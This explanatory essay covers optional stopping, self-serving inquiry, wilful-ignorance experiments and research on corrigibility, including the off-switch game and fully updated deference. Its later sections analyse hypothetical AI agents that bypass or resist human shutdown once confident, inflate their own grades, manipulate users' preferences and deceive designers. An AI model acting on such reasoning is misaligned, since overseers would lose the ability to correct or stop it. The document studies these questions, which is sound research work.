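Suppose an agent tests a new scoring rule by checking whether it predicts past clients' choices. The rule succeeds half the time. The agent runs at most two tests, stops at the first success, and reports the proportion of successes.

Half the time, the first test succeeds and the agent reports 1. A quarter of the time, it fails and then succeeds, so the agent reports 0.5. In the remaining quarter, both tests fail and it reports 0. The average report is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625, although the true rate is 0.5 and the agent invented no results. With up to three tests the average would be 0.667, and with no limit it would be 0.693.

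Now suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior, under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule. Its estimate is the mean of its posterior. The table shows what the agent expects before it starts.

| Results | Probability under the prior | Proportion reported | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Failure, success | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
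| Failure, failure | 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 |

The average of the estimates is 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/2, which is where the agent began, so it can't expect to raise its own estimate by choosing when to stop. A reader who sees every result can calculate the same estimates as the agent, even without knowing why it stopped. But the stopping rule misleads a reader who sees only the reported proportion. If that reader sees a score of 100 per cent and assumes that it comes from two tests, they will arrive at 3/4 when the evidence supports only 2/3.

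In ordinary statistics, researchers call this practice optional stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) notes that it can make standard tests reject true hypotheses much more often than their stated error rates imply. The paper also warns that different authors mean different things when they say that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping.

The guarantee for the Bayesian agent depends on how good its prior is. If the true rate is 0.5, its estimate averages about 0.52 after selective stopping, compared with 0.5 if it always runs two tests. Under the uniform prior, underestimates for other rules balance this excess. For example, if a rule always succeeds, stopping after one test leaves the estimate at 2/3, when a second test would have raised it to 3/4. But if most of the rules an agent tests have success rates near 0.5, nothing balances the excess. *Why optional stopping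 can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) similarly finds that conclusions are more sensitive to the choice of prior under optional stopping than when the number of tests is fixed.

An honest agent can also gain from selective stopping when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a designer will adopt the scoring rule if the Bayesian estimate is above 0.6. If the agent always runs two tests, the estimate passes 0.6 only after two successes, which happens with probability 1/3. If the agent stops at the first success, the estimate passes 0.6 with probability 1/2. The average estimate is the same in both cases, but the designer adopts the rule more often when the agent stops early. In a third of the cases where the first test succeeds, a second one would have failed and prevented adoption.

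There is a limit to this. If an estimate starts at 0.5 and has a chance q of ending at 0.9 or more, its average final value is at least 0.9q. That average has to be 0.5, so q is at most 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Salow mentions a person who wants at least 0.9 support for the claim that they are popular and stops inquiring as soon as they have it. If they start at 0.5, their chance of success is at most 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they found out the truth.

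### Influence without secrets

*A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) studies this kind of power in groups. One person, such as the chair of a hiring committee, controls how long the group gathers evidence, and someone else then makes the decision. Everybody sees each piece of evidence at the same time, so the chair has no private information and reveals nothing by ending the discussion. But the chair can influence the result by calling a vote at a favourable moment.

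Suppose a committee gains 1 by hiring a good candidate and loses 3 by hiring a bad one, so it should hire only if the candidate is at least 75 per cent likely to be good. The probability starts at 50 per cent. The chair wants to hire regardless, and requests small pieces of evidence until the probability reaches 75 per cent or the candidate is certainly bad. It reaches 75 per cent two times in three, because the final probabilities of 75 and 0 per cent must average to the initial 50. The committee then hires, with an average gain of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. If the chair instead gathered evidence until the truth was clear, the committee would hire only good candidates and gain 0.5 on average.

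Good's theorem still holds here, but the chair's stopping rule takes away everything the committee could have gained from the free evidence.

The chair has less influence when the others can easily find things out for themselves. Suppose the committee can learn the truth by giving up 0.3. At 75 per cent, a check would prevent an average loss of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the committee would check. To avoid that, the chair has to keep gathering evidence until the probability reaches 90 per cent, where a check would prevent an average loss of only 0.3. The committee then hires five times in nine and gains an average of 0.33. Brocas and Carrillo prove that the advantage from controlling the evidence disappears when the decision-maker can acquire information freely. An easy independent check is therefore valuable to a person who relies on an AI agent's evaluations, even if they seldom use it, because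 the agent has to provide enough evidence to make the check unnecessary.

### Letting others bear the cost

An agent can also refine its measure honestly and still refine it too much. In the budget example, with stakes of 100 and a cost of 0.01 per answer, the best plan was to get 100 answers, which cost 1 in total and left an expected loss of 1. Suppose the assistant's score counts the client's loss in full but only a quarter of the cost of the answers, because other people spend the time answering.

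Each answer now seems to the assistant to cost 0.0025, so it collects 200. The client's loss falls to 0.5, but the answers cost 2, so the total rises from 2 to 2.5. The assistant counts only 0.5 of that cost, so its own total falls from 1.25 to 1. The cost it ignores rises from 0.75 to 1.5.

If the assistant bears a share s of the cost, it collects 1/√s times as many answers as it should, and the total becomes √s + 1/√s. With a share of one quarter, the total is 2.5, which is 0.5 above the minimum. With a share of one hundredth, the assistant collects 1,000 answers and the total is 10.1, about five times the minimum. Because of the square root, the waste stays small when the assistant bears most of the cost, but it is still large when the assistant bears almost none.

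The opposite arrangement leads to too little refinement. If the assistant bears the whole cost of the answers but only a quarter of the client's loss, it collects only 50 answers. The client then loses 2, the answers cost 0.5, and the total is again 2.5. An assistant whose score depends mainly on finishing quickly is in this position.

The resulting measure doesn't show that the assistant asked too many questions. The assistant's estimates are more accurate after 200 answers than they would have been after 100, and no answer is biased. A reviewer who checks only whether the measure improved will approve of every extra question, because the waste shows up only in the time people spent answering.

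### A test for self-serving refinement

Steering, selective stopping and shifting costs all make the agent's choice depend on something that shouldn't affect it. This suggests a test with two parts. The first is to compare the agent's refinement with what it would have chosen, with the same knowledge and abilities, under three conditions:

- It judges results by the best estimate of the true objective that its own choice can't shift.
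- It counts every cost in full, whoever bears it.
- It gains nothing from the score itself.

Refinement is self-serving if the agent's actual choice is worse by that standard and the agent's own gain explains the difference.

The robot that walks to its mother for an answer it already knows fails the test. It accepts the 0.4 penalty for walking only because its score depends on having asked. The robot that goes to its father passes if he is as good a guide as the mother, because a shorter walk is a real benefit.

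**An agent that benefits from doing the right thing.** Suppose the assistant asks for 100 answers, which is the best number, and its developer pays it a bonus for being thorough. The bonus doesn't make the refinement self-serving, because the assistant would have chosen the same number without it. An agent that cared only about the bonus might also ask for 100, so this case alone can't distinguish the two. If the stakes fell to 25, the best number would be 50. An agent that refines for the client's sake would then ask for 50 answers, while the other would ask for as many as the bonus rewarded. The test therefore has to examine how an agent's choices vary, because a single choice is often too little evidence.

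An assistant that honestly overestimates the stakes by a factor of four collects the same 200 answers as the assistant that bears a quarter of the cost. Once someone tells it the real stakes, the first assistant asks for fewer answers. The second already knows the real stakes, so it will ask for fewer only if it has to count the whole cost.

Stopping at the first success is right when the agent needs only one. An assistant looking for a hotel with a free room should stop calling when it finds one. It goes wrong only if it then reports that 100 per cent of the hotels it called had rooms and presents this as an estimate for the town.

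It may make no sense to say that a trained program chose something for its own benefit. In that case, the second part of the test can be applied to its training. If training that didn't reward a flattering score would have produced the same stopping rule, the score doesn't explain the rule. But it may be hard to remove everything a program could gain from a flattering score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines models that grade their own work, and distinguishes improving the work from inflating the grade. It cautions that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because the model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

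The test requires an estimate of the true objective, and a reviewer may have nothing better than the agent's own measure. The reviewer can still judge some cases. When the child accepts a penalty to ask its mother, it does worse under both candidate reward functions, so the reviewer can object without knowing which career is right. The reviewer can also check what the child would do if the rewards were swapped. If medicine became the easy career, the child would ask its father instead. The swap gives it no reason to think its father is better informed, so the change shows that it was choosing which parent to ask based on the answer it wanted.

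The hardest cases arise when the agent's questions change what the person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at 100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third theory.

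Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it can also hold a person to views they would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot that kept to a client's original preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious.

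One of the eight requires the system to do at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences the person might come to have. If a line of questioning is worse than no questioning under every set, it fails the first part of the test no matter which set is right. But when the sets disagree, as Bob's do, this requirement may permit only inaction, and the first part of the test can't be settled until someone decides which preferences have authority.

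The second part can still help. In another of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks for fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow, so it might reasonably ask whether she has changed her mind. But suppose it asks every evening until she gives up the diet, because she is easier to satisfy when she isn't dieting. If the assistant would not have asked had the diet been the easier goal to serve, its questions are self-serving, even though nobody has settled what Alice really wants.

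## Do people stop inquiring when the answer suits them?

One way to detect self-serving refinement is to compare what the agent does with what it would do if it had nothing to gain. Experimenters have made this comparison with people, mostly by offering them free information about how a choice will affect someone else. Many people decline the information, and they act less generously when they can decline it. Researchers disagree about how much of this is self-serving, because people also decline information out of laziness or confusion.

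### Leaving the button unpressed

The best-known experiment is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). A decider chooses between two options that determine how much money they and a stranger receive. Option A pays the decider $6 and option B pays $5. In the baseline condition, the decider knows that A gives the stranger $1 and B gives the stranger $5. In the hidden-information condition, the stranger's payoffs are equally likely to be these or the reverse, and the decider can find out which for free by pressing a button.

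*Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* reports that 26 per cent chose A in the baseline. In the hidden-information condition, 44 per cent did not press the button and 63 per cent chose A.

Suppose the decider values each dollar the stranger gets at w dollars of her own. When their interests conflict, B lowers her pay by $1 and raises the stranger's by $4, so if she knows about the conflict, she should choose B if w is above 1/4. If she doesn't look, she should choose A, because it pays her more and both options pay the stranger $3 on average. The information is worth (4w − 1)/2 to her if w is above 1/4, and nothing otherwise. In the baseline, 74 per cent chose as if w were above 1/4. If the hidden-information group was similar, at least 18 per cent of its members declined free information that was valuable by the standard they would have applied if informed.

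By the same reasoning, people should look more often when the stranger has more to gain. *Inconvenient Truths* (Van der Weele, 2013) found that the size of the stranger's possible benefit had little effect, but that people stayed ignorant more often when generosity cost them more.

### How common is wilful ignorance?

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. On average, 40 per cent avoided the information, and the option to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Vu describes this as a fall from 55 to 39 per cent. Most participants were between 22 and 38, according to Simply Psychology's *Choosing Not to Know May Undermine Altruism*. In a later experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, the gap averaged 20 points, as Vu and Molho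 report in *Reluctant altruism* (2025).

Results vary widely around these averages. Across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua (2025) compare in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. An early version of the meta-analysis, *Willful Ignorance*, found that country, student status and whether a study had been published did not explain the variation in people's choices. Features of the decision matter more. In Grossman and Hua's review, people looked more often when information was cheaper and less often under time pressure. Ignorance also fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the payoffs were revealed by default. Some studies, including *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game*, found no effect.

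### Stopping partway

The button gives the whole answer at once, but evidence often arrives in pieces, and a person can stop after any of them. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. Some believed that a change meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The strips never changed colour, and those who took this as bad news waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

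Decision Science News describes another of their experiments, in which people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. People who liked him kept turning cards, apparently hoping to find something good to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

Psychologists call this motivated scepticism, but some of it may be good reasoning. Suppose one person in 20 has the deficiency and the test is right 90 per cent of the time. The chance of having the deficiency is then only 32 per cent after a bad result and 0.6 per cent after a good one. A healthy-looking person therefore has more reason to repeat a test that came out badly than one that came out well. People may also read too much into evidence they like, so a few cards seem to settle the matter.

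Chen and Heese (2020), in *Fishing for Good News*, designed an experiment that controls for both possibilities. Each of 496 people in Bonn chose between options x and y, one of which would take €4 from another participant. All knew that x had a 35 per cent chance of being harmless. Before choosing, they could draw as many balls as they liked, for free, from a box of 100. The box held 60 white balls and 40 black ones if x was harmless, and the reverse if x was harmful. After every draw, the screen showed the correct updated probability. About half of the participants earned an extra €1.25 if they chose x. The others, the control group, earned the same either way.

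One white ball raises the probability that x is harmless from 35 to 45 per cent, and a second raises it to 55 per cent. Someone who keeps drawing until the probability reaches 55 per cent, or until x is almost certainly harmful, will reach 55 per cent about 64 times in 100. By choosing when to stop, people can influence their own conclusions in the same way that a committee chair can influence a decision by timing the vote.

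Participants with a bonus at stake leaned this way. Their rate of stopping was 25 per cent lower than the control group's when they had seen more black balls than white, and 15 per cent higher when they had seen more white than black. The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), but the tendency falls far short of the extreme strategy. Half of all participants drew five balls or fewer, although 100 draws would have taken about 30 seconds and made them almost certain of the answer.

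Confusion is an unlikely cause, because the effects were larger among people who scored above the median on a short reasoning test (32 and 27 per cent). Chen and Heese detected no effect among the rest. But this comparison doesn't directly test the difference between the two groups, and each group has only about half the sample.

The bonus did not clearly increase the harm. The other participant escaped the €4 loss in 68 per cent of cases with the bonus and 73 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Chen and Heese estimated that if people had gathered evidence like the control group but chosen like those with the bonus, the other participant would have escaped the loss in 62 per cent of cases. So the bonus made people choose worse on the same evidence, but it also led them to gather evidence that spared more people. People in the control group had also stopped early,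 out of indifference or because they felt sure enough, while the bonus gave people a reason to continue after bad news.

In the version published in 2026, Chen and Heese are more cautious. They report no evidence of extra harm and say that biased searching may be the reason. Selective inquiry can still do harm elsewhere. In *Selective exposure reduces voluntary contributions* (2025), Innocenti and Rohde found that it lowered contributions to a public good in a large German sample. A biased inquiry is worse than an unbiased one only if the unbiased inquirer would have put in enough effort.

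### Excuse, effort or plain selfishness?

The usual explanation for why people don't press the button is self-image. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models people as judging their own character by what they do. A decider who takes $6 knowing that the stranger gets only $1 has to admit to being selfish. If she doesn't look, she can go on thinking that she would have been fair had she known. She may be protecting her image only in her own eyes, since *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the original result in a double-blind experiment.

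A simpler explanation is that selfish people don't look because the answer wouldn't change their choice. The pooled results allow a rough check. People who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were simply told, at about 62 per cent against 55. If 60 per cent of people look, the generous ones among them make up 37 of every 100 people. When everyone is told, 55 of every 100 are generous, so the other 18 must come from the 40 who don't look. About 45 per cent of those 40 would therefore have been generous if told, and the rest would have been selfish anyway. This assumes that choosing to look doesn't itself make people more generous.

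Vu and colleagues take the 7-point difference as evidence that distraction can't be the only reason people don't look, since distracted people would be as generous as anyone else. They are right, but the difference could come entirely from selfish people who had no use for the answer, so it doesn't show that the 45 per cent wanted an excuse. The fact that ignorant people nearly always take the $6 doesn't show this either. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, point out that the $6 is the sensible choice for anyone who hasn't looked, whatever their reason.

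In an earlier paper by Grossman and van der Weele, *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), many people revealed the stranger's payoffs after they had decided but not before. This suggests that laziness didn't stop them from looking earlier, since the effort of a click should have put them off both times. But an offer that comes after the decision may also attract more attention, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

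Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, instead removed the decider's stake. In their control condition, the money that would have gone to the decider went to another stranger, so the decider had no selfish act to excuse. They also tested payoffs that gave the first person the same amount under both options, which left no conflict between the two people. Some deciders had to say whether they wanted to see the information before they could choose between the options. The table shows the percentage of deciders who avoided the information in the one study that included all these conditions.

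| Condition | Decider is paid | Another stranger is paid |
|---|---|---|
| Original structure of payoffs | 65 | 52 |
| First person's pay is the same under both options | 47 | 45 |
| Same pay, and the decider must say whether to look | 25 | 20 |

In the first row, removing the decider's stake reduces avoidance by only about a fifth. Over four studies, the reduction was between 19 and 34 per cent. Exley and Kessler treat this as the most that self-image can explain, and some of it probably comes from people who wanted the larger payment and didn't care about the answer. The older method, which subtracts the rate of selfish choices from the rate of ignorance, would have attributed more than half of the avoidance to self-image. The version they published in 2023, with 6,421 participants, reaches the same conclusion.

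The second row is the most surprising because nearly half of people didn't press the button to find out which option was better for the second person, even though they had nothing to lose by looking. When Exley and Kessler told people the payoffs, 92 per cent chose the option that was better for that person. Having to answer the question cut avoidance by about half, which suggests that much of it was inattention or a wish to skip a step.

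Tho Pesch and colleagues followed the same people across several situations to look for patterns in each person's choices. Over ten days, 878 online workers divided money between themselves and a charity, or between two charities. The share who stayed ignorant was 22.5 per cent when their own money was at stake, 20.4 per cent when they had to weigh one charity against another, and 13.5 per cent when one option was plainly better.

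When people's own money was at stake, 33 per cent of the choices made without the information came from those who ignored it in all three situations, which suggests inattention. Another 19 per cent came from people who ignored it whenever there was a trade-off, and who may dislike such choices. Only 21 per cent came from people whose behaviour fully fitted using ignorance as an excuse. They stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake, and they were generous when informed but selfish when they could avoid knowing. Exley and Kessler's method puts this last share at 9 per cent on the same data.

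These labels are approximate, because a person can fit a pattern by chance. About 17 per cent of participants were generous when informed and selfish when they could stay ignorant, but 3 per cent did the opposite, which no theory of excuses predicts. The study may also understate inattention, because participants ignored information less as the days went on, and the situation with one plainly better option always came last.

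Wanting an excuse therefore seems to explain between a tenth and a third of wilful ignorance in these experiments. Most of the rest comes from people who would have been selfish anyway, dislike trade-offs or don't bother to look. The reason makes a large practical difference, because someone who wants an excuse will resist being informed, while an inattentive person may only need to be asked.

### Inquiry into consequences and inquiry into values

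The button shows the decider what the stranger will get, but it doesn't help her work out how much a stranger's dollar should count, which would be refinement in the strict sense. An experiment on self-assessment comes closer. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2020) let people choose what kind of feedback they would receive about how their IQ ranked against others'. People chose feedback that made bad news less noticeable and was less informative than the feedback people chose about a random number. They then adjusted their beliefs less when they received the muted bad news. They were choosing how they would be measured, although the measurement was still of a fact and not a value.

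People can also use ignorance to keep to the standard they profess. Grossman and Hua describe people who avoid seeing their own payoffs so that they won't be tempted to act selfishly. They add that this is rare, and that small changes in wording or incentives often make it disappear.

The percentages in these studies come mostly from students and online workers deciding about a few dollars, and they can't be used to predict how often other agents would do the same. The self-image explanation applies only to an agent that judges itself by its own acts and wants to approve of them. Chen and Heese show that the same bias arises under much weaker assumptions, in an agent that simply maximises its own gain subject to a rule against acts that are too likely to harm someone. If the rule forbids x whenever it is more likely than not to do harm, the agent will keep drawing while x is forbidden and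 stop as soon as white balls outnumber black by two.

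## Does uncertainty about its goal keep an agent asking and deferring?

An AI agent that is sure of its goal has no reason to ask about it. Some researchers therefore propose agents that are unsure what people want, which gives the agents a reason to ask questions and to let people overrule them. But this reason can disappear once an agent thinks it has learned enough.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch the robot off. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U, the action's value to her.

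*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. An AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Rob lets Alice decide, she approves six times in ten, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Deferring therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once.

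Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the robot's other choices, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. As in Good's theorem, the robot gains because the human's decision reveals whether U is positive. If a power cut instead stopped 40 per cent of Rob's bookings at random, waiting would be worth only 6, so Rob should book at once.

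The gain shrinks as Rob becomes more confident that the booking is good. It also shrinks if Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer. The last column of the table shows how often she can be wrong before Rob does better by bypassing her, assuming she is equally likely to err whichever answer is right.

| Possible worth of the booking | Book at once | Let Alice decide | Gain | Highest tolerable error rate |
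|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A penalty for asking has a similar effect. If asking Alice subtracts 1, Rob should ask her only in the first two cases.

For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from deferring as

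σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human approves an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow her interests. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose Alice approves a booking worth −10 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth −40 only 2 per cent. If Rob's range is −40 to 60, deferring to her still adds about 6.5. If it is −10 to 90, deferring loses about 0.5. Rob would therefore consult Alice in the first case and bypass her in the second, although she is equally reliable in both.

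A robot shouldn't always defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. A designer could encourage deference by making a robot less certain about its goal than its evidence warrants, but this would make the robot less useful. In their simulations, the loss of usefulness was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

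### Listening without deferring

Neth argues that the game's result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the robot values information, which it may not do if its beliefs are imprecise or it doubts that it will update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent has reason for such doubt.

Neth also shows that an agent can value information and still not defer. Suppose Rob's range is −10 to 90 and Alice's answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If she says no, there is still about a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel. The booking is worth 45 on average if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't, so its expected value after a no is about 2.8. Rob loses nothing by listening, but it will book whatever she says. Deferring would mean giving up the option to ignore her, which would lower the expected value from 40 to 39.7.

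This may be sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to make an agent safe even if its designers couldn't specify its goal correctly. Neth points out that specifying the right prior over goals is presumably just as hard, and that an agent with a strange prior could confidently do something irreversible.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reply that human error makes it more important to model uncertainty. They prove that a robot will remain under an error-prone human's supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility. They also argue that approximate updating is better than ignoring uncertainty, though they concede that an AI might not update at all. Their theorem gives a necessary condition for deference, so it is compatible with Neth's conclusion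 that uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference.

Even a perfectly rational human may not know what the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and 5 on version 2.0.

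If the assistant always waits for approval without telling her which code it has, she should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. If it could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would average 2.

Full communication therefore removes the agent's reason to bypass the human, but Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make an agent defer less, as can giving the human more information. They also prove that an agent that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her.

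### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

Suppose Rob can stop Alice from cancelling and can learn exactly what the hotel is worth to her by reading her old bookings. Rob would then book only when that value is positive, for an expected payoff of 18, the same as if it deferred to an Alice who never makes mistakes. If her answers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, deferring yields only 16.7, so Rob does better by bypassing her.

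Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If an agent accepts correction only because the correction gives it information, it has no reason to accept correction once it has learned everything it can. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

In the blog's example, an AI is equally unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI can now rule out blue paperclips, but if it guesses between the other two goals, it can expect only half of the maximum value. Suppose people would achieve 60 per cent of the maximum by themselves. Letting them switch it off is better than guessing, but the AI would achieve 100 per cent if it resisted, found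 out which goal is right and then pursued it.

Russell replied that continuing to observe is itself an action, and an agent unsure whether people would allow it should ask them first. The agent might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes. This argument applies the off-switch theorem again, so it also depends on people answering reliably. An agent that expects them to refuse by mistake has the same reason as Rob to bypass them.

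Yudkowsky argued that an agent stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, which can happen before the agent is certain. The agent can also foresee reaching this point, so it may resist being switched off even while it still has much to learn.

### Where the fault lies

Resistance isn't always harmful. If the true goal is among those Rob considers possible, and Rob interprets the evidence correctly, it will learn what Alice wants. Overruling it could then leave her worse off by her own standard. Resistance does harm when Rob has learned the wrong goal because its prior or its interpretation of the evidence was faulty. On this view, the problem is faulty learning, so fully updated deference isn't a strong argument against goal uncertainty.

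This reply is right about the source of the harm, but people want an off switch mainly in case the learning goes wrong. Even if an agent is uncertain about its goal, its designers must find a learning procedure that eventually reaches the right one. The uncertainty can still be useful for a while, when the agent has a lot to learn and knows it.

Russell is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about what the agent would learn. He argues that it should become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior excluded the right one, which a good prior wouldn't do. He adds that if it learned a goal that gave people 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still be much better off than by their own efforts. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would give the agent a goal far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the crux of their disagreement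 is whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

In a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says he doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling and gives two other reasons for doubt. Designers would find it hard to guarantee that the agent's candidate goals include the true one. They would also find it hard to ensure that the agent correctly interprets its observations as evidence about goals, because that interpretation rests on an assumption they have to choose. If designers solved both problems, Shah would be content with an agent that prevented people from switching it off. He calls such an agent "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means willing to let people correct it or shut it down.

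Both errors can affect Rob. Suppose the hotel is really worth −30 to Alice, but Rob's prior allows only values from 0 to 20. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so Rob has to treat her refusal as a mistake. Or suppose its prior is good, but it assumes that Alice chose her past hotels, when her employer chose them. Each further record of her stays makes Rob more confident of the wrong answer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives formal examples in which errors in the agent's reward model remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He recommends looking for safeguards that require less of the system to be correct, such as one small module that programmers can verify.

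An agent that knows its goal may still accept correction if it expects people to notice its mistakes in pursuing that goal. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, calls a goal settled when the agent expects no help from people in either learning the goal or pursuing it. For such an agent, the possibility that people will overrule it is only a drawback.

A benevolent goal doesn't necessarily remove this drawback. Suppose an agent maximises the total welfare of eight billion equally well-off people, and 800 of them can overrule it. Destroying all the welfare of those 800 would reduce the total by one part in ten million, so a small gain elsewhere could outweigh the loss. Clark's argument assumes that the agent adds up welfare in this way and that controlling the overseers harms nobody else.

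### Uncertainty or information?

A post by michaelcohen argues that expected information gain, rather than uncertainty itself, makes an agent cautious. An agent that expects to learn nothing more acts on its average estimate, as Turner's agent did. He measures expected information gain as the relative entropy between the agent's later beliefs and its present ones, averaged over what it might observe.

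The post adds that this gain falls to zero "pretty fast". Shah objected that the theorem it cites shows only that the gain eventually approaches zero. The author conceded this but said he believed the total gain over all time is finite.

An agent with 1,024 equally likely candidate goals needs 10 bits of information to identify the right one, so that is the most it can expect to learn about its goal from all its observations. If it asks 1,000 questions, it can expect an average of at most 0.01 bits from each. The information could still come late or in bursts, so this limit doesn't determine how soon the agent will stop being cautious.

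Rob has a reason to defer only if it expects Alice's decision to be better than its own. Information gain doesn't quite measure this either, because an answer can be informative without changing Rob's choice.

Some language-model agents already have similar stopping rules. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that ask a clarifying question only when they expect to gain enough information to justify the interaction. An agent that confidently misunderstands its user will therefore stop asking. The survey also notes that handing over a decision helps most before the agent takes an irreversible step, so a user who waits for the result may be too late to correct the mistake.

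### An agent that avoids learning its goal

In *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, Garcia (2024) proposes nearly the opposite design. An "oblivious" agent receives a score from a hidden function, minus a penalty for what it knows about that function. It can't inspect the function but can use it to score possible outcomes. After choosing an action, the agent forgets the score but can't delete anything else from its memory.

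When the agent misbehaves, its designers explain what it did wrong, which reveals something about the hidden function and triggers the penalty. The agent can avoid the penalty by predicting what they would object to and not doing it. Suppose the hidden function assigns 10 to an outcome the designers would object to and 6 to an acceptable one. If correction is certain, any penalty above 4 makes the acceptable outcome better for the agent. Garcia argues that this works for any hidden function, and works better as agents get better at understanding people.

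The agent might instead deceive its designers. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed 8 if the agent has an even chance of avoiding detection, and 400 if its chance is 99 per cent. Garcia notes that a large enough penalty always exists unless the agent is certain to succeed. But the designers have to set the penalty before they know how good the agent will be at deception.

The design also gives up much of the benefit of asking. An agent trying to learn its goal gains useful information from a correction, but an oblivious agent receives it as a punishment. The oblivious agent therefore has a reason to avoid conversations that might reveal its hidden function, even if they would also help it understand what people want. Garcia acknowledges that the agent might try to change people's intentions so that they no longer object. Nobody had tested the design when he proposed it, and he was unsure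 whether it could work for language models.

### Deference that doesn't depend on information

Another approach makes the agent obey a shutdown command whether or not the command gives it new information. Benavoli and colleagues propose a score with two parts, the first for obeying the command and the second for the task. The agent compares options on the second part only when they tie on the first, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience.

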